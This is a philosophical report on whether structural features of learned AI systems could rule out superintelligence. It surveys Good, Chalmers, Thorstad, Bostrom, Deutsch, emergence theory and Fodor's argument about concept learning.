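# Can superintelligence in learned systems be ruled out on structural grounds?

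## The question, and what a structural argument must show

Superintelligence is a hypothetical level of machine ability far above that of the best humans in practically every intellectual domain. Today's leading AI systems are learned systems, which means their behaviour comes mainly from numbers that a training procedure has adjusted on data or feedback, not from hand-written rules. Whether such systems could become superintelligent depends partly on progress, money and time, but some authors think no amount of these would help, because the architecture of learned systems, the data they train on, or the nature of computation itself rules superintelligence out. An opposing camp holds that if capability keeps growing, new kinds of cognition must follow.

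The first of these camps relies on structural arguments. A structural argument starts from how people build or train a class of systems, not from how well those systems have performed so far, and concludes that no system in the class can have a given property.

### How learned systems work

A neural network consists of simple processing units in layers, with a number, the weight, on each connection between units. Numbers that encode the input (pixels, or fragments of text) enter the first layer, and each later layer computes new numbers from the layer before it. Training works by correction. The developer runs an example through the network and measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and an algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. Over n examples, training pushes down the average error

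(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f is the network, xᵢ an input, yᵢ the desired output and ℓ a measure of the mismatch between output and target.

Nobody specifies what a network's intermediate layers should compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These internal states are representations, meaning that they carry information about something and the system uses them in its processing. Representational elaboration is the growth, refinement and recombination of representations through training, scale or use. Researchers can observe some of this process. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a method that compares saved snapshots of a language model from different points in its training and sorts internal features by whether they emerge,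 persist or disappear. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports evidence that symbol-like structure can form during learning in networks that nobody had supplied with symbols.

Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass a sequence through a fixed number of layers and use a mechanism called attention to identify which parts of the input are most relevant to one another. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text over an enormous body of writing. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model produces outputs and the algorithm strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The reward may reflect human preferences, or it may come from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that determines whether an answer is correct.

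Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, and read them back before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle: "dark in the morning light, lives up high until ground, sits dry until drowned". A model that responds immediately answers "a sugar cube". A model with a chain of thought considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compares each with the clues, and answers "a coffee bean". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this kind of backtracking and self-checking to reinforcement learning. Developers then turn the model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and a computer to operate. An agent can plan, act, check the outcome and try again.

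### From human-level AI to superintelligence

The classic definition of superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* described a machine that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The idea concerned learned systems from the start, since Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, with an instructor teaching it much as one teaches a child.

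In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A system could outclass every living scientist at science and still fall short of AI++, so a proof that AI++ is impossible might not rule out superintelligence in the ordinary sense. For the purposes of the argument, Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside whether the system is conscious or "really" understands. He also does not count greater speed as greater intelligence, a distinction similar to the one other writers draw when they speak of quality superintelligence.

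The argument runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow.

So there will be AI++. Each step has a time limit, centuries for the first and decades for each of the others. Each step is also qualified by "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

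Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too. The second premise relies on extendible methods. If machine learning yields a human-level system, for example, a better algorithm or longer training will probably yield a better one. The third premise depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation can build a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability will grow more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. The argument would also work with programming ability in place of intelligence, provided that better programmers can build still better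 programmers and that other abilities rise as programming ability does.

Chalmers sorts the ways this could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. His structural obstacles are an upper limit on intelligence that humans are already near, a human level too low to create anything smarter, and diminishing returns, where a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. A correlation obstacle would mean that the self-improving ability grows but the abilities people care about do not grow with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, where the capacity exists but nobody exercises it. He thinks the most likely obstacles of all are motivational. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to critics, he concedes that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is even possible, and that much depends on the proportionality thesis.

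### Diminishing returns as an empirical obstacle

Chalmers calls diminishing returns "structural" because they concern the shape of the space of possible minds and how much is gained by searching it. In this report, a structural argument is one about how a particular class of systems works, such as a proof that transformers stop improving at some level. The best-developed objection to Chalmers is not structural in this sense, because it relies on evidence that past research has slowed down.

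Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that ideas get harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. The number of new drugs approved by the US regulator per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from more than forty in the 1950s to fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because firms added more people and capital. Thorstad adds that progress is limited by physical constraints, such as heat and the size of atoms, and by bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can run at most ten times faster. He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

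Thorstad is equally critical of the evidence for proportionality. Chalmers had cited Turing, whose design ability was supposedly only a little greater than an average person's, yet who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, and that it confuses intelligence with skill at design. His reply seems right, because one favourable data point cannot support a claim about dozens of generations.

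But diminishing returns do not always imply a ceiling. If gains start at 10 per cent and halve each time, as in Chalmers's illustration, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. If they shrink only as slowly as 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 per cent and so on, the total grows without limit, though ever more slowly. Thorstad says that his reasons do not make an intelligence explosion physically impossible, but put the burden of proof on those who predict one. He is also arguing against fast, sustained growth, so most of his case would not apply to a superintelligence that arrived slowly.

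New measurements can also weaken an empirical case, though they could not weaken a valid proof of impossibility. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a performance measure that rises exponentially, and there is now a candidate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. This does not refute the point about returns to computing power, because software tasks are not general intelligence and a good part of the gain came from using more computation. But it does make "linear at best" look too strong as a description of performance over time.

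### Must, can and cannot

People who argue about superintelligence in learned systems often confuse three claims. Let A be a class of systems and P a property, such as superintelligence or some new cognitive ability.

- Cannot: for every system in A, at any size, with any training and any tools, P is absent.
- Can: at least one system in A, at some size, with some training and some tools, has P.
- Must: every line of systems in A whose capability keeps growing eventually acquires P.

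Published "cannot" claims come close to this form. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the general intelligence of a human, cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms "regardless of scale". Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and argue that no machine will ever achieve AGI, a claim they call "modal and universal". If either claim is true, the systems it covers cannot reach superintelligence either. But Bui's claim covers systems of every size only within "current" paradigms, so if a system did achieve AGI, a defender could always reply that it had left the current paradigm. Nothing can count against the claim unless someone fixes the boundaries of A beforehand.

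With A fixed, a single member of the class that has P, at one size and after one kind of training, makes "cannot" false, however many other members have failed. Failures alone do not prove that P is impossible for the class. Turing (1950) made this point about claims that no machine would ever be kind, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought people had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and narrow in purpose, and had concluded that machines must be that way. He said many of the limitations came from very small storage capacity, at a time when even a thousand digits had until recently been rare. Landgrebe and Smith accept the same logic, though it works against their own position. After several pages on flawed and contaminated AI benchmarks, they grant that the flaws weaken the case for general intelligence without showing it to be impossible.

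Concluding too much from the failure of a "cannot" argument is the opposite mistake, and it is just as common. A hole in the proof leaves the claim unproved, but the claim may still be true. Even a real counterexample establishes only "can". If one network acquires P after a lucky choice of data while a thousand others of the same size never do, "cannot" and "must" are both false. "Can" is also ambiguous, because some setting of the weights might give a network P even though no feasible training procedure would find it.

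### Four checks

A structural argument should make clear which of its premises are proved and which are conjectures. Turing saw no harm in conjecture so long as readers could tell it from established fact. That tends to be hard with structural arguments, because they often combine a theorem with an unproved premise about intelligence, and the conclusion then looks as certain as the theorem. Landgrebe and Smith fairly object that some of their opponents rely on an unproved principle of physics, that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. But their own conclusion also depends on a conjecture, that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as the brain.

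It also matters whether the class covers systems as people use them. Theorems limit what a transformer can compute in one pass through its layers, but a model with a chain of thought makes thousands of passes, with later ones using the output of earlier ones, and an agent can write a program and run it. Landgrebe and Smith build their case on supervised learning, where low error on training examples doesn't guarantee low error once conditions differ from those examples. They are right about the guarantee, but it would take a separate argument to show that its absence also limits a system that learns from a verifier or tests its answers before giving them.

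To rule out superintelligence, a structural argument must show both that a limit exists and that it falls below superintelligence. In the symposium on Chalmers's article, Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create anything beyond the class of ordinary computers, and so can't reach AI++ (superintelligence). Chalmers answered that if humans themselves belong to that class, then it already contains mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein, and Bringsjord had given no reason to think that any human is near the top of it. *Can intelligence explode?* (Hutter 2012) considers possible bounds on intelligence in general, which would also have to be shown to fall below superintelligence to support a "cannot" claim.

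A structural argument must also be consistent with human intelligence. Humans are finite, physical, and learn from limited experience. If an argument's premises apply equally to them, it proves that human intelligence is impossible, so at least one premise is false. Turing used a version of this reply against critics who cited theorems on the limits of machines. He said they had assumed, "without any sort of proof", that the human intellect has no such limits. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection and exempt the brain, which they say responds adequately to unprecedented situations with no preparation. Because they are strict materialists, they cannot justify the exemption by appealing to anything non-physical. Evolution produced this ability without a mathematical model of anything, and they have to explain why training could not produce it too.

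An argument that set the ceiling exactly at the human level would still pass this last check, since humans show only that human-level intelligence is possible. Anyone making that argument would have to explain why the ceiling is there. Chalmers finds it extremely unlikely that evolution, an undirected process, came close to the limit of what computation allows, but he offers this as a judgement of plausibility, which a proof to the contrary would override.

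## What would count as a qualitatively new cognitive property

Arguments for a ceiling at the human level often depend on whether anything above human thought could differ from it in kind. The answer depends on what "in kind" means, and it is easy to choose a definition that decides the question in advance. Chae (2026), in *Emergence of Superintelligence from Collective Near-Critical Dynamics in Reentrant Neural Fields*, defines superintelligence as a distinct dynamical phase of a cognitive system, regardless of its performance. A disturbance to such a system fades quickly in some directions and slowly in others. Chae calls the system superintelligent if disturbances fade very slowly in a substantial share of directions however large the system grows, while its overall level of activity remains stable. Superintelligence therefore differs in kind from ordinary cognition by definition. But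 a system could meet this criterion and still play chess badly, or outperform every living scientist without meeting it.

A qualitatively new cognitive property is usefully defined as an ability that differs in kind, and not only in speed or amount, from the abilities of a stated system. The same ability can be new compared with one system but not with another.

### New compared with what?

A model can do something that an earlier version could not. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites a test of three-digit addition on which a language model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. The ability was new compared with the smaller models but not compared with humans, since schoolchildren could already do such sums.

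An ability or representation can also be new compared with the training data. Researchers trained a transformer called OthelloGPT only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which none of the training examples contained. Krakauer and colleagues doubt this case. A later study described the representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and there was only weak evidence that the network used it to predict moves. Even if the original finding holds, human players also represent the board, so the representation would not be new compared with human cognition.

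Novelty compared with humans matters most for superintelligence, and the best example is recent. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI system Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859. Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as code for Lean, a program that checks proofs (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The number theorist Kevin Buzzard remarked that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*). But the proof was built largely from existing human mathematics. According to another number theorist, it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years (cited in Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

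"New to humans" is still ambiguous. It could mean that no human has done the thing, that no human could do it in a lifetime, or that no human could do it even with unlimited time and paper. The Riemann proof is clearly new in the first and weakest sense, but it does not follow that it is new in either of the stronger ones. People who argue about whether AI can go "beyond" human thought often switch between these three senses.

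A new kind of ability need not be a higher one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that humans can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. Some fish can sense electrical fields, but that doesn't make them superintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any way of weighing all possible goals and environments to place every mind on a single scale would be arbitrary. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, sometimes within the same domain. If they are right, a new kind of ability in a learned system would be little evidence of how close the system was to superintelligence.

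### Weak and strong emergence

People who expect growth to bring new abilities often call them emergent, a word with at least two meanings. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it from the low-level facts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if it is merely unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Strong emergence would require new fundamental laws of nature. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of it. He argues that a complete physical description of a brain would still leave out what it is like to be the person who has it.

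Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* defines weak emergence without reference to anyone's surprise. A property of a whole system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the facts about the parts, but only by simulating their interactions step by step, because no formula gives the result sooner.

His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns are easy to predict. A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, because each has three living neighbours and no dead cell beside the block has more than two. But a pattern of five cells called the R pentomino expands wildly and throws off smaller patterns that glide away across the grid. To find out whether it will grow forever,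 someone has to run it, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. A much faster calculator would get the answer sooner, but it would still have to go through the same steps.

Only weak emergence matters for a capability. A language model is a program that computes each output by arithmetic from its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses. If the model can prove a theorem, anyone who ran the same arithmetic would get the proof. Strong emergence might matter to whether the model is conscious, but superintelligence depends on what a system can do. A new ability would need nothing beyond arithmetic, so the fact that computers only do arithmetic is not an objection to superintelligence.

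Weak emergence also makes it risky to infer a system's abilities from a short description of how it works. Conway, who invented the Game of Life, proved that streams of gliding patterns in the game can act as signals and form a working computer, but someone who knew only its two rules would be unlikely to guess this. Inferring a language model's abilities from the description "it only predicts the next word" carries a similar risk.

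But a system can be unpredictable in detail and still be firmly limited overall. Bedau also describes a variant in which a living cell survives only with exactly three living neighbours. In his account, every starting pattern soon collapses into a few small patterns that are stable or repeating, though it takes a simulation to find out exactly where any given one will end up. Learned systems could be limited in a similar way. However, Bedau inferred his law of collapse from watching many runs, and a structural argument would need a proof.

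### "More is different" and "less is more"

Krakauer and colleagues think most talk of emergence in language models misuses the term, including the common use of "emergent abilities" for skills that appear suddenly as models grow. On their account, something new has emerged when a new, simpler description of a system still predicts its behavior. Following water molecule by molecule requires tracking the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics replaces these with a few bulk variables, such as mass and pressure, and still predicts how the water will flow. The physicist Philip Anderson called this "more is different". The difference is in the new variables, which need not appear suddenly.

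One proposal lists five conditions, at least some of which should hold for a cognitive property to count as qualitatively new. The conditions are that adding components produces a new internal organisation, that the system goes through something like a phase transition, that it compresses information and uses the compressed version, that it discovers a new "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and that what it learns on one task carries over to others. Researchers can check the first four only by looking inside the network. A jump in a test score isn't enough, since a program may not work until its last piece is in place.

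Emergence is especially hard to establish in language models because training adjusts every parameter individually to fit an enormous body of text. If that text already contains most of what there is to know about the world, training may have programmed the models' abilities in. The case for emergence weakens as the text contains more of that knowledge.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities but no intelligence, because it can't adapt its procedures to a new purpose. Intelligence, in their view, means solving many problems with few ideas, or "less is more". For example, physicists have carried the inverse square law by analogy from gravity to electrostatics and acoustics. They conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models is provocative but incomplete, and that emergent intelligence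 remains unproven.

Their criteria give "new in kind" a testable meaning. Their verdict on intelligence is less useful for forecasting superintelligence, because it concerns how efficiently a system gets its results. They expect language models to exceed humans in many capabilities, as calculators have in arithmetic. A system that outperformed the best humans at practically everything by brute force would fail their test and still be superintelligent.

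Their verdict also predates the mathematical results of 2026. In October of that year, OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in them and has no doubt that human mathematicians who understood the ideas could put them to all sorts of new uses. Reusable ideas are what one would look for under "less is more". But they are evidence from output, and Krakauer and colleagues would want to see what happened inside the network.

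### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. Pablo and Leo's *Quality superintelligence* adds Bostrom's condition that a quality superintelligence be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

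The forms suit different tasks. Ten people looking for one fact online may find it only slightly sooner than one person, while someone who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. A collective does best on work its members can split up and do in parallel. Bostrom says the forms differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually build the others. For instance, a fast enough team of human-level engineers might design a mind of higher quality.

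Bostrom expects machines to surpass biological minds mostly because of hardware and copying. Electronic components can be about ten million times faster than neurons, a computer need not fit inside a skull, and software is easy to edit and duplicate. But discoveries may grow more slowly than the number of minds. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter estimates from four lists of significant advances that the number of advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blames poor organisation, while others reply, much as Thorstad does, that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because better organisation would help a collective superintelligence but would not bring back the easy discoveries.

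### Is anything above human thought?

Some people argue from the universality of computation that a quality superintelligence could not have thoughts beyond human reach. A person following rules with pencil and paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, given enough time and paper. In conversation with Patel in *David Deutsch*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that hardware therefore limits human thought only in speed and memory, and that people can extend both with the same technology that a faster machine would use. Deutsch holds that there is only one type of person, and *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his term for people, "universal explainers". If he is right, humans could also reach any explanation that an artificial mind could.

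The opposing idea is what the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure. A mind is closed to something if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that thing. McGinn suggested that human minds may be closed to how the brain produces consciousness. According to Deutsch, the astronomer Martin Rees thinks that extraterrestrials might understand something as far beyond humans as quantum mechanics is beyond apes, and that no brain add-ons would help humans understand it. Deutsch replies that any special hardware for having such concepts would itself be a computer, so an artificial device could do the same job and people could connect it to their brains.

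Deutsch's reply allows for extensive changes to the brain. In the same interview, he says that an ape could probably run a fully human intellect after intricate changes to its neurons. By that standard, apes' hardware does not prevent them from understanding quantum mechanics either, even though no actual ape can understand it. Deutsch would answer that humans, unlike apes, already have the software that makes them universal explainers. But that is a claim about explanation, and it does not follow from the theory of computation. Someone could work through a proof-finding program by hand, one operation at a time, and produce a correct proof without understanding any of it.

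Universality also leaves out how long a computation takes. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* includes the objection that a truly universal computer has infinite memory and is infinitely programmable, that humans have neither property, and that a quantitative limit can therefore amount to a qualitative one. The 175-billion-parameter model from the addition test needs roughly two operations per parameter to produce one fragment of text. A person doing one operation per second without sleeping would need about 11,000 years to produce the same fragment.

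Speed alone can determine whether a problem is solvable in practice. Suppose a puzzle consists of n yes-or-no choices, only one combination works, and a wrong combination gives no hint about the right one. There are 2ⁿ combinations. A person who tests one per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year for 50 years gets through 360 million, enough to cover every combination of 28 choices. Testing every combination of 40 choices would take about 3,000 such careers. A machine that tests a billion combinations per second would need about 18 minutes, though it performs the same test as the person.

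With 100 choices, the machine would need about 40 trillion years. But if the choices fall into five separate groups of 20, and each group can be tested on its own, there are only about 5.2 million combinations to test, and a person could finish in 182 working days. Noticing the groups saves far more time than the machine's speed does, and one would expect a quality superintelligence to be good at noticing them. Once someone had pointed out the groups, though, any patient person could follow the solution.

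The Riemann proof may turn out to be similar. At ten seconds a line, reading all 17 million lines of Lean code would take about 24 years of full-time work. But according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), Alpöge guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. He also admitted that the written version ran to 60,000 pages, and that his first figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. If his guess is right, the length of the code is a poor guide to whether the proof is beyond human thought.

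None of this refutes cognitive closure. It is hard to see what could, because nobody can give an example of a thought that humans can't think, and a problem that is merely hard would also be expected to go unsolved for a long time. Even if humans are closed to some things, that would not show that learned systems can go further, because they might be closed to the same things.

### Is it only better equipment?

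Some critics of the word "superintelligence" say that it describes only better equipment. The advantages people cite are faster processing, more memory, instant sharing of knowledge and many copies, and these critics argue that none of them changes the basic operations of thought. They add that a good solution must be one its author could in principle explain to a human with enough time and background, so a result that nobody could ever follow would not be intelligent.

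Faster hardware is not evidence of a new kind of thought. The requirement that humans could follow the result is harder to defend. The Lean community certified the Riemann proof the day after its release, before anyone could explain why the theorem was true, and the proof would be just as correct if nobody ever could. The phrase "enough time" also hides the difficulty, as the puzzle with 40 choices shows.

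The comparison between apes and humans is a harder case for the argument. If they differ only in equipment, then equipment was enough to produce language, mathematics and science, and more of it might produce further large advances. If they differ in kind, then a new kind of thought has already appeared once, and the critics need a reason to think humans are the last case. A fixed list of basic mental operations would give them one only if someone could show that the list is complete. An ape could not have imagined algebra, so our being unable to imagine another operation does not show that the list is complete.

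A system might be superintelligent even if the critics are right that no thought differs in kind from human thought. Suppose a system matched first-rate researchers in every field and ran as 10,000 copies, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. In a year it would do a million researcher-years of work, minus the time lost to duplicated effort and waiting for experiments. If the extra work led to much better results, the system would be superintelligent in the ordinary sense. It might not qualify under Chalmers's measure of intelligence, which excludes speed, but its effects on the world could be as large as those of a system that did.

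Ruling out qualitatively new cognitive properties would not rule out superintelligence, because Bostrom's speed and collective forms would still be possible. Even his quality form might be possible, since it requires only that the system do tasks humans cannot do in practice. To exclude the speed and collective forms, a structural argument would have to show that learned systems cannot match good human researchers, or that running them faster and in more copies would not produce much better results.

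## Whether learning can produce richer representations than it starts with

One way to show that learned systems can never match good human researchers would be to show that learning adds nothing to what a learner starts with. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued for something close to this in the 1970s, although he was writing about children. If he was right and his argument carries over to neural networks, then training can only recombine concepts that were available from the beginning and can never supply a missing one.

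### Fodor's argument

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor assumed that people think in an internal language whose words are concepts. Some concepts are primitive, and thinkers build others from them. The language's expressive power includes everything a thinker could express by combining primitives, whether or not anyone ever does.

Fodor had a strict idea of learning. If a blow on the head left someone with a new concept, that would not count, because nothing the person had observed would have been a reason for having it. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, trace three versions of the argument he built on this idea. The 1975 version comes to five steps:

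1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test a hypothesis only by stating it in concepts already available.
3. The correct hypothesis has the same content as the concept the learner is trying to acquire.
4. So the learner could express that concept before learning it.
5. So learning never increases expressive power.

In a typical experiment on concept learning, people look at shapes of various sizes and colours and try to work out which the experimenter calls a "dax". Someone who decides that a dax is anything small or red has used the concepts SMALL, OR and RED to form that hypothesis. The examples only changed how confident they were in a hypothesis that was already available to them. Without RED, or the means to build it, they could not have tested the right hypothesis.

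Fodor also used the argument against Jean Piaget, who thought children pass through stages with increasingly powerful logics. Fodor's contribution to the October 1975 debate between Piaget and Noam Chomsky, organised by Piattelli Palmarini, was published in 1980 as "On the impossibility of acquiring 'more powerful' structures". Suppose a child's logic has AND, OR and NOT but no way to express ALL. The child can think that this swan is white and that swan is white, but no finite string of ANDs can express ALL if the number of objects is unlimited. To learn ALL, the child would have to consider a hypothesis such as "an ALL sentence is true when every object fits the description", which already contains the idea.

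So far this leaves room for learning composed concepts. Fodor's more notorious claim, that people are born with concepts such as CARBURETOR, also requires most everyday concepts to be primitive. His evidence for this premise was that attempts to define them had failed. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) contains the transcript of a symposium at which he dropped the premise. He now argued that anyone who can think about a property has the concept of it. Anyone who can consider the hypothesis that bachelors are unmarried men therefore already has the concept BACHELOR, whether or not it can be defined.

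At the same symposium, Fodor conceded that concepts needn't be innate even if nobody can learn them, because a mind might acquire them through some process other than testing hypotheses. Imprinting in young birds is an example. If adjusting a network's weights is a brute causal process of this kind, his argument doesn't apply to it. If the adjustment counts as testing hypotheses, the argument applies to networks and humans alike, and humans still developed quantum mechanics from whatever they started with. To conclude that networks are more limited than people, a defender of the argument would have to add that humans start with a richer stock of concepts than any network could, and Fodor's argument doesn't support that claim.

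### From "three" to every number

Carey (2004), a developmental psychologist, observed that some researchers doubt radical change in children's concepts because nobody has named a learning mechanism that could produce it. Her proposed mechanism is bootstrapping, which she developed at length in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), using number words as the main case.

Children learn to recite "one, two, three" long before they know what the words mean. Psychologists call a child a two-knower if the child can hand over one or two objects on request but grabs a handful when asked for three or more. Children spend about a year learning the meanings of the first three or four number words, one at a time. Then, at around three and a half, they suddenly understand all the number words they can recite. Infants have one system that tracks up to three or four objects exactly and another that estimates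 larger quantities, but neither can represent exactly seven.

On Carey's account, the count list is at first a string of placeholders. The child knows that "four" comes after "three", but not that it means one more. Once the child has matched the first few words to small sets, they can notice that moving one word along the list goes with adding one object. By extending this pattern, the child learns what "five", "six" and "seven" mean. Carey thus denies step 2, since the child can know the structure of the list before having the concepts to interpret it. Carey (2014) maintains that this learning increases expressive power.

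Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006), in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, reply with a thought experiment about three-year-old twins. Fran and Jan can both recite the number words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word in the list always means one more object. Fran goes on to learn the ordinary English list, but Jan is taught a list that starts again after nine. Jan says "none" when shown ten cookies and "one" when shown eleven. She follows the rule as faithfully as Fran does, yet her system has only ten numbers. The rule leads to the natural numbers only for a child who already knows how the list continues, so on this view bootstrapping presupposes the structure that Carey wanted it to explain.

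Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012), in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*, built a working model of the transition. The model starts with some basic operations: recognising sets of one, two or three things, combining and splitting sets, simple logic, stepping along the count list, and recursion, which lets a program call itself. Every program that takes a set and returns a number word, and that these operations can express, is a hypothesis. The model ranks them by Bayes' rule,

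P(L | data) ∝ P(data | L) × P(L),

where L is a program. The first factor is high when L predicts the words that speakers use for the sets in view. The second factor, the prior, favours short programs and penalises recursion.

With little data, the best program answers "one" for a single object and has no answer for anything else. Programs that also handle two and then three objects overtake it. Finally a recursive program wins:

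- If the set has one member, answer "one".
- Otherwise take one member away, run this same program on what remains, and answer with the next word in the list.

Given three ducks, the program removes one and runs again on the remaining two, then removes another and runs on the last one. The final run returns "one", the run before it returns the next word, "two", and the original run returns "three". The same few lines work for any set size up to the end of the count list. In the main simulation, the penalty made a recursive program about 70 billion times less probable, before any data, than an otherwise equal program without recursion, but the evidence still outweighed it. When the modellers labelled the sets using a system that restarts after five, the model learned that system instead.

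Piantadosi and colleagues accept that a learner must be able to express its hypotheses from the start, but they deny that being able to express a concept means already having it. None of their model's basic operations goes from one number to the next, and nothing in the model functions as "seven" until it has learned the recursive program. They only partly answer Rips and colleagues, because their model is given a count list on which the next word is always a new one, and they admit that they have not shown how children learn that the list works this way. According to a footnote, one of the three critics suggested that this was the problem the critics had meant.

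Das, Cheyette and colleagues object in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that earlier models of this kind build in all the pieces the final concept needs. In their own model, the learner invents a new type of object, a number symbol with its own operations, by analogy with small sets. Their model also better fits the finding that extra practice at counting low numbers speeds up the leap in three-knowers. The earlier model predicts no effect, because three-knowers already get those words right. But the new model searches among 75 candidate systems that the modellers specified, so a nativist could raise the same objection to it.

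The complaint can seemingly be made against any learner described precisely enough to simulate. The starting state and the possible inputs always determine a range of possible outcomes, so a nativist can call whatever happens "latent". But a learner that gets no further than "three" has a range of possible outcomes too. If every learner's results are latent in this sense, we learn nothing about how far a particular learner can go from calling its results latent.

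### Being able to express a concept and having it

The philosopher Georges Rey defends Fodor by distinguishing possessing a concept from manifesting it. On his view, children already possess the number concepts, and experience only makes them usable. Rule and Piantadosi think this notion of innateness is vacuous. They also argue that expressive power was the wrong thing to measure. If the mind is computationally universal, as in Deutsch's argument, its expressive power is already at the maximum, and adding any concept that a computer could have would not increase it.

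Real minds have limited memory, so learning can expand the range of thoughts they can form. Rule and Piantadosi imagine a mind that can combine at most five symbols at once, so it can't form a thought that needs six primitives. If it learns and names two combinations of three primitives each, it can combine the two names to express such a thought. Five names for groups of five primitives cover 25 primitives, and five names for groups of 25 cover 125. Step 5 of Fodor's argument is therefore false for any learner with limited memory. Fodor accepted that such limits exist but thought them theoretically uninteresting, and he framed his argument for minds with unlimited resources.

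Deigan, in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo* (2023), finds a gap between steps 2 and 4. Someone who hits a bullseye by luck may be unable to hit it again. Similarly, a learner that generates hypotheses at random may come across the right one even though it could not have called it up at will. Once the learner has tested and labeled the hypothesis, it can call it up at will from then on. Information theory gives a way to measure this gain. Singling out one of 2ⁿ equally likely hypotheses takes n bits of information, which the learner did not have when it had only the list of hypotheses.

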